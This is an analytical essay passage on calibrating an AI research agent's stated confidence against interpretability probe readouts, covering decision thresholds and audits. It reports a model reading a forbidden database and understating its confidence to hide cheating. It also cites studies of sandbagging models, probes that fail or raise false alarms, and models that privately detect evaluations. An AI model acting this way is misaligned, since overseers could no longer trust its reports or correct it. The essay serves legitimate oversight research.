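Suppose the laboratory finds 200 settled claims about training methods that the agent stated with 90% confidence. The readout averaged 0.85 on half of them, and 84 of those 100 claims were true. It averaged 0.60 on the other half, and 58 were true. The readout was therefore well calibrated on these claims, but the agent's stated confidence was too high, since only 71% of them were true.

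With this record, a reading of 0.84 for M would suggest about an 84% chance that M works, and a reading of 0.60 about 58%. The manager can use the lower figure without knowing why the two confidences differ. The agent may have exaggerated, or it may have honestly believed a number that was too high, in which case she can keep trusting its sincerity while lowering her confidence in M.

This record has more mismatches than the earlier figures assumed. We should expect this, because a readout that usually matched an overconfident agent would be overconfident too.

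She shouldn't always adjust her confidence all the way to the readout, because the agent's stated confidence may contain information that the readout lacks. Suppose the readout was 0.60 on 100 claims and 60 of them were true, so it was perfectly calibrated at that value. Suppose also that the agent stated 90% for 50 of these claims, of which 33 were true, and 60% for the other 50, of which 27 were true. A claim with a stated 90% and a readout of 0.60 then has a 66% chance of being true. The laboratory should look up claims whose two figures are both close to M's.

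Evidence from real models mostly favors correcting stated confidence toward a probe's estimate. On the two models that the forecasting researchers left unchanged, the probes had calibration errors of 0.054 and 0.102, compared with 0.287 and 0.255 for stated confidence. On their own forecasting model, the probe was still better calibrated than stated confidence on unfamiliar questions, but its error rose from 0.044 to 0.140 on those drawn from Al Jazeera, where stated confidence had an error of 0.178. A correction that works on familiar claims may therefore be too large or too small for a new kind of claim.

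In one of their tests with competition mathematics, however, the model's stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe. This model had been trained to state well-calibrated confidence, and after the researchers rescaled its statements, their calibration error was 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe. The probe was still better than the alternatives at ranking right answers above wrong ones. So if a laboratory has already trained its agent this way, a mismatch may be a reason to doubt the probe's number more than the agent's.

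### How likely does M have to be to work?

The manager also has to consider what happens if she is wrong. Let B be the benefit of using M if it works and L the loss if it doesn't, both compared with not using it. If p is the probability that M works, using it gains

pB − (1 − p)L

on average. This is above zero when

p > L / (B + L)

If a failure would do twice as much harm as a success would do good, L = 2B and the threshold is 67%. She should use M before any check, when the probability is 68%, and after a match. A mismatch lowers the probability to 64%, so she should then hold M back. If L = 4B, the threshold is 80%, and she should hold M back whatever the check finds. With these figures, the check can change her decision only if L is between about 1.8 and 2.2 times B.

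That also limits how much the check is worth. When L = 2B, using M without a check gains 0.04B on average. The check finds a mismatch 22.5% of the time, and avoiding M in those cases saves an average of 0.087B, so running the check is worth about 0.02B. An experiment that showed conclusively whether M works would be worth 0.64B, over 30 times as much. In general, such an experiment is worth the smaller of pB and (1 − p)L, which is largest when p is at the threshold. When L = 4B, the check is worth nothing to this decision, but a conclusive experiment would still be worth 0.68B.

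When deciding about a single conclusion, a laboratory may gain more from a readout that predicts correctness than from one that isolates sincerity. In the record of 200 claims, where the readout tracked the truth, the chance of success after a match was 84%, above even the 80% threshold. The check would then be worth about 0.10B when L = 4B and 0.13B when L = 2B.

L is hard to estimate when the failure is a model deceiving people unnoticed, but the laboratory can partly control it. If the laboratory first uses M on a model with limited access and keeps monitoring that model for deception, L may fall from 4B to 2B, which lowers the threshold from 80% to 67%. This only helps if the monitoring could catch deception that the agent's tests missed. A monitor that uses the same test prompts would leave L about the same.

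### What to do with each result

When both confidences are high, as with a stated 90% and a readout of 0.84, the manager should compare the track record with her threshold. If claims like this one are true 70% of the time and she needs 80%, the match isn't a reason to use M. Any remaining effort is better spent checking what the comparison couldn't cover, such as whether the agent's test would detect a model that misleads people by leaving things out.

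If the agent's stated confidence and the readout agree at a low level, say 40% and 0.45, she usually shouldn't use M yet. M hasn't necessarily failed, since the agent may just lack evidence, and she can ask it which experiment would change its confidence most. If that experiment is cheap, the laboratory should run it, because M may be worth a lot if it works. But if both are at 5%, the agent is nearly certain that M doesn't do what the claim says.

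If the agent states 90% and the readout is 0.60, she should plan with a lower probability until someone has explained the difference. That probability is 64% if the readout's record bears only on sincerity, or 58% if the record of 200 claims applies. She shouldn't ask the developers to remove the gap through training, because she could then learn little from later matches.

In the opposite case, the agent states 60% and the readout is 0.90. If L is larger than B, wrongly raising her confidence to match the readout does more harm than wrongly leaving it low. The agent may have found a problem too late for the readout to reflect it, so she should ask it why it gave the lower figure. If nobody finds a reason, M belongs on the list of methods to test again.

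Understated confidence can also hide misconduct. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, during Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview came across the answer to a numerical task in a database it wasn't supposed to read. The model gave a confidence interval that was "tight but not implausibly tight" instead of admitting it had seen the answer. A tool that translates activations into text produced a description of the model trying to cheat while keeping plausible deniability.

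Here the model was apparently more confident than it stated, and its answer came from the leaked solution. Someone who only corrected the model's confidence upward would have better estimated how likely the answer was to be correct, but would have missed the cheating. The manager should ask where the research agent's evidence came from whenever its stated confidence is well below the readout.

### When to investigate the whole system

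After a mismatch, the agent is still probably sincere. An investigation can be worthwhile anyway, because insincerity about M would probably affect other work as well. Say the laboratory relies on many conclusions from this agent, and exaggerated confidence across all of them would cost it 20B in total. An investigation that uncovers such exaggeration 80% of the time would save, on average,

0.156 × 0.8 × 20B = 2.5B

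after a mismatch. The same calculation gives 0.8B before the check and 0.3B after a match. If the investigation costs 1B, only the mismatch justifies it. This assumes that an agent that misstates its confidence in M does the same elsewhere, which is uncertain if it exaggerates only the claims that matter most.

The investigation may be useful even if the agent turns out to be sincere. A faulty probe could be giving misleading results about other agents, and honest overconfidence would affect the agent's other conclusions too.

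Investigators should first save the agent's logs and activations, before anyone questions it about the mismatch or changes its instructions. They should then test the readout, because this is quick and the readout is the most likely source of the mismatch if most mismatches come from sincere statements. They can repeat the readout with another prompt and on claims with known answers before turning to the slower tests for other causes.

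*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) shows that a readout can both help and mislead an investigation. One team trained models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team tried to identify those models. Probes for deception were arguably the second team's best method in the first phase. They gave strongly raised scores on one underperforming model, Cedar, across many tests. But the first team had also trained some models to use odd phrasing, such as double negatives, which caused many false alarms. On another underperforming model, Oak, the probe scores were no higher when the model was hiding its abilities than when the researchers gave it the password that made it stop hiding them.

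The second team measured each model's probe scores on ordinary, harmless conversations to get a baseline. The manager's investigators can do the same with the research agent's routine claims. They should also include fiction and other harmless role-play, since *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* notes that laboratories want probes that don't mistake such role-play for deception. If the probe also scores low on this material, its score of 0.60 for M means little.

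If the mismatch persists, people should read the agent's raw results before they look for a motive. In the example, they would find the nine relapses the agent had set aside. Those cases are evidence about M whether the agent lied, made an honest mistake or had nothing to do with the mismatch. Testing how the agent responds to different rewards would not provide direct evidence about M, so it can come later.

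It isn't clear how much internal tools add to such an investigation. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites a study in which these tools failed to improve an AI agent's auditing of other models. It also describes mixed results from comparisons between probes and monitors that see only a model's output. But the paper itself reports probes that worked very well in the setting built by Cooney and colleagues, where earlier detectors had struggled. Probes may therefore be improving, but a laboratory would still have to test them on its own agent's claims about research.

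### Conclusions that others can and can't replicate

Suppose a second team repeats the work on M using tests it designs itself. The team would get a favorable result 90% of the time if M removes the deceptive behavior, but only 30% if M hides it. A favorable result raises the chance that M works from 68% to 86%, and an unfavorable one lowers it to 23%. When L = 4B, this replication is worth about 0.23B to the decision, although the check on sincerity was worth nothing.

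Much of that value comes from designing new tests. If the second team copied the first agent's prompts, it might get a favorable result 95% of the time if M works and 90% of the time if M only hides the behavior. Success would then raise the chance that M works from 68% to 69%, the same as a match. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even research tasks that seem clear-cut involve such choices. A search for dangerous behavior, for example, requires deciding which behaviors to look for and how to interpret what the model did, and a replication that copies those decisions can't correct them.

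When people can replicate conclusions, the check mainly helps them choose which to replicate first. A laboratory with 40 conclusions from its agent and time to replicate 12 might expect about nine mismatches. It could replicate those and three randomly chosen matches, so that it also learns how often matched conclusions are wrong.

Some conclusions, such as an assessment of how likely a new model is to cause a disaster, don't allow this. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage of automation in which people still combine the evidence to judge whether the next AI is safe. Later, AI agents increasingly make that judgment themselves and may use concepts unfamiliar to people.

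The manager would then have no good record for estimating figures like 70% and 30%. A match might be one of the few pieces of evidence she has, but the lack of other evidence doesn't make it stronger. It would be better to split the conclusion into parts that people can test and to make the decision easier to reverse, which reduces L. If neither is possible and a mistake would be very costly, she may have to decide not to rely on the agent, even when everything she can check looks good.

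### How much weight developers give to internal readouts

Decisions about releasing a model are often of this kind, and Anthropic now uses internal readouts when making them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that the company used before it released Claude Opus 4.6. The tool has two parts, both starting as copies of the model under study. One translates an activation into a text description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards both parts when the reconstruction is close to the original.

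This training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, although the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. The descriptions also don't give a probability to compare with a stated 90%. In the audit, they revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present these findings as case studies and confirm them with independent methods, such as other interpretability techniques. In another test, AI agents with the tool did better than those without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. This result is more favorable to internal tools than the auditing study cited in *Telling FIBS*.

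If a model behaves differently when it believes people are testing it, its honesty in tests may not carry over to its ordinary work. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, its report assessing the model, describes experiments, including tests of deception, that suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated. A laboratory could similarly suppress those representations in its research agent and see whether the agent's stated confidence in M changes. In the system card for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model's internal representations can apparently distinguish most evaluations from real use. Anthropic found only modest effects on behavior but considers the trend worth watching closely.

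Readouts can also influence how developers interpret a model's misconduct. In the case of the leaked answer, and in others where early versions of Mythos Preview broke rules, the readouts suggested that the model knew what it was doing. According to Transformer, Anthropic was still "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal. The company called the model its best aligned to date but said it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released. So Anthropic didn't judge the model as a whole solely by evidence of concealment in particular cases.

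Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists four kinds of evidence for Mythos 5.2: interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. Anthropic assessed the risk of unsafe behavior in high-stakes situations as low. But the model more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than any earlier recent Claude model except its sibling Fable 5.2, and Anthropic said this made Mythos 5.2's behavior in real use harder to predict.

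Outside testing doesn't always cover honesty. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) evaluated how much the model might speed up AI research but, according to its summary, did not try to assess the model's alignment. Someone deciding whether to trust that model's stated confidence would need other evidence.

A model's actual behavior can outweigh reassuring test results. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes a change in its risk assessment to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Similarly, if even one of the nine relapses that the agent blamed on bad translations is genuine, M hasn't removed the deceptive behavior, whatever the readout shows.
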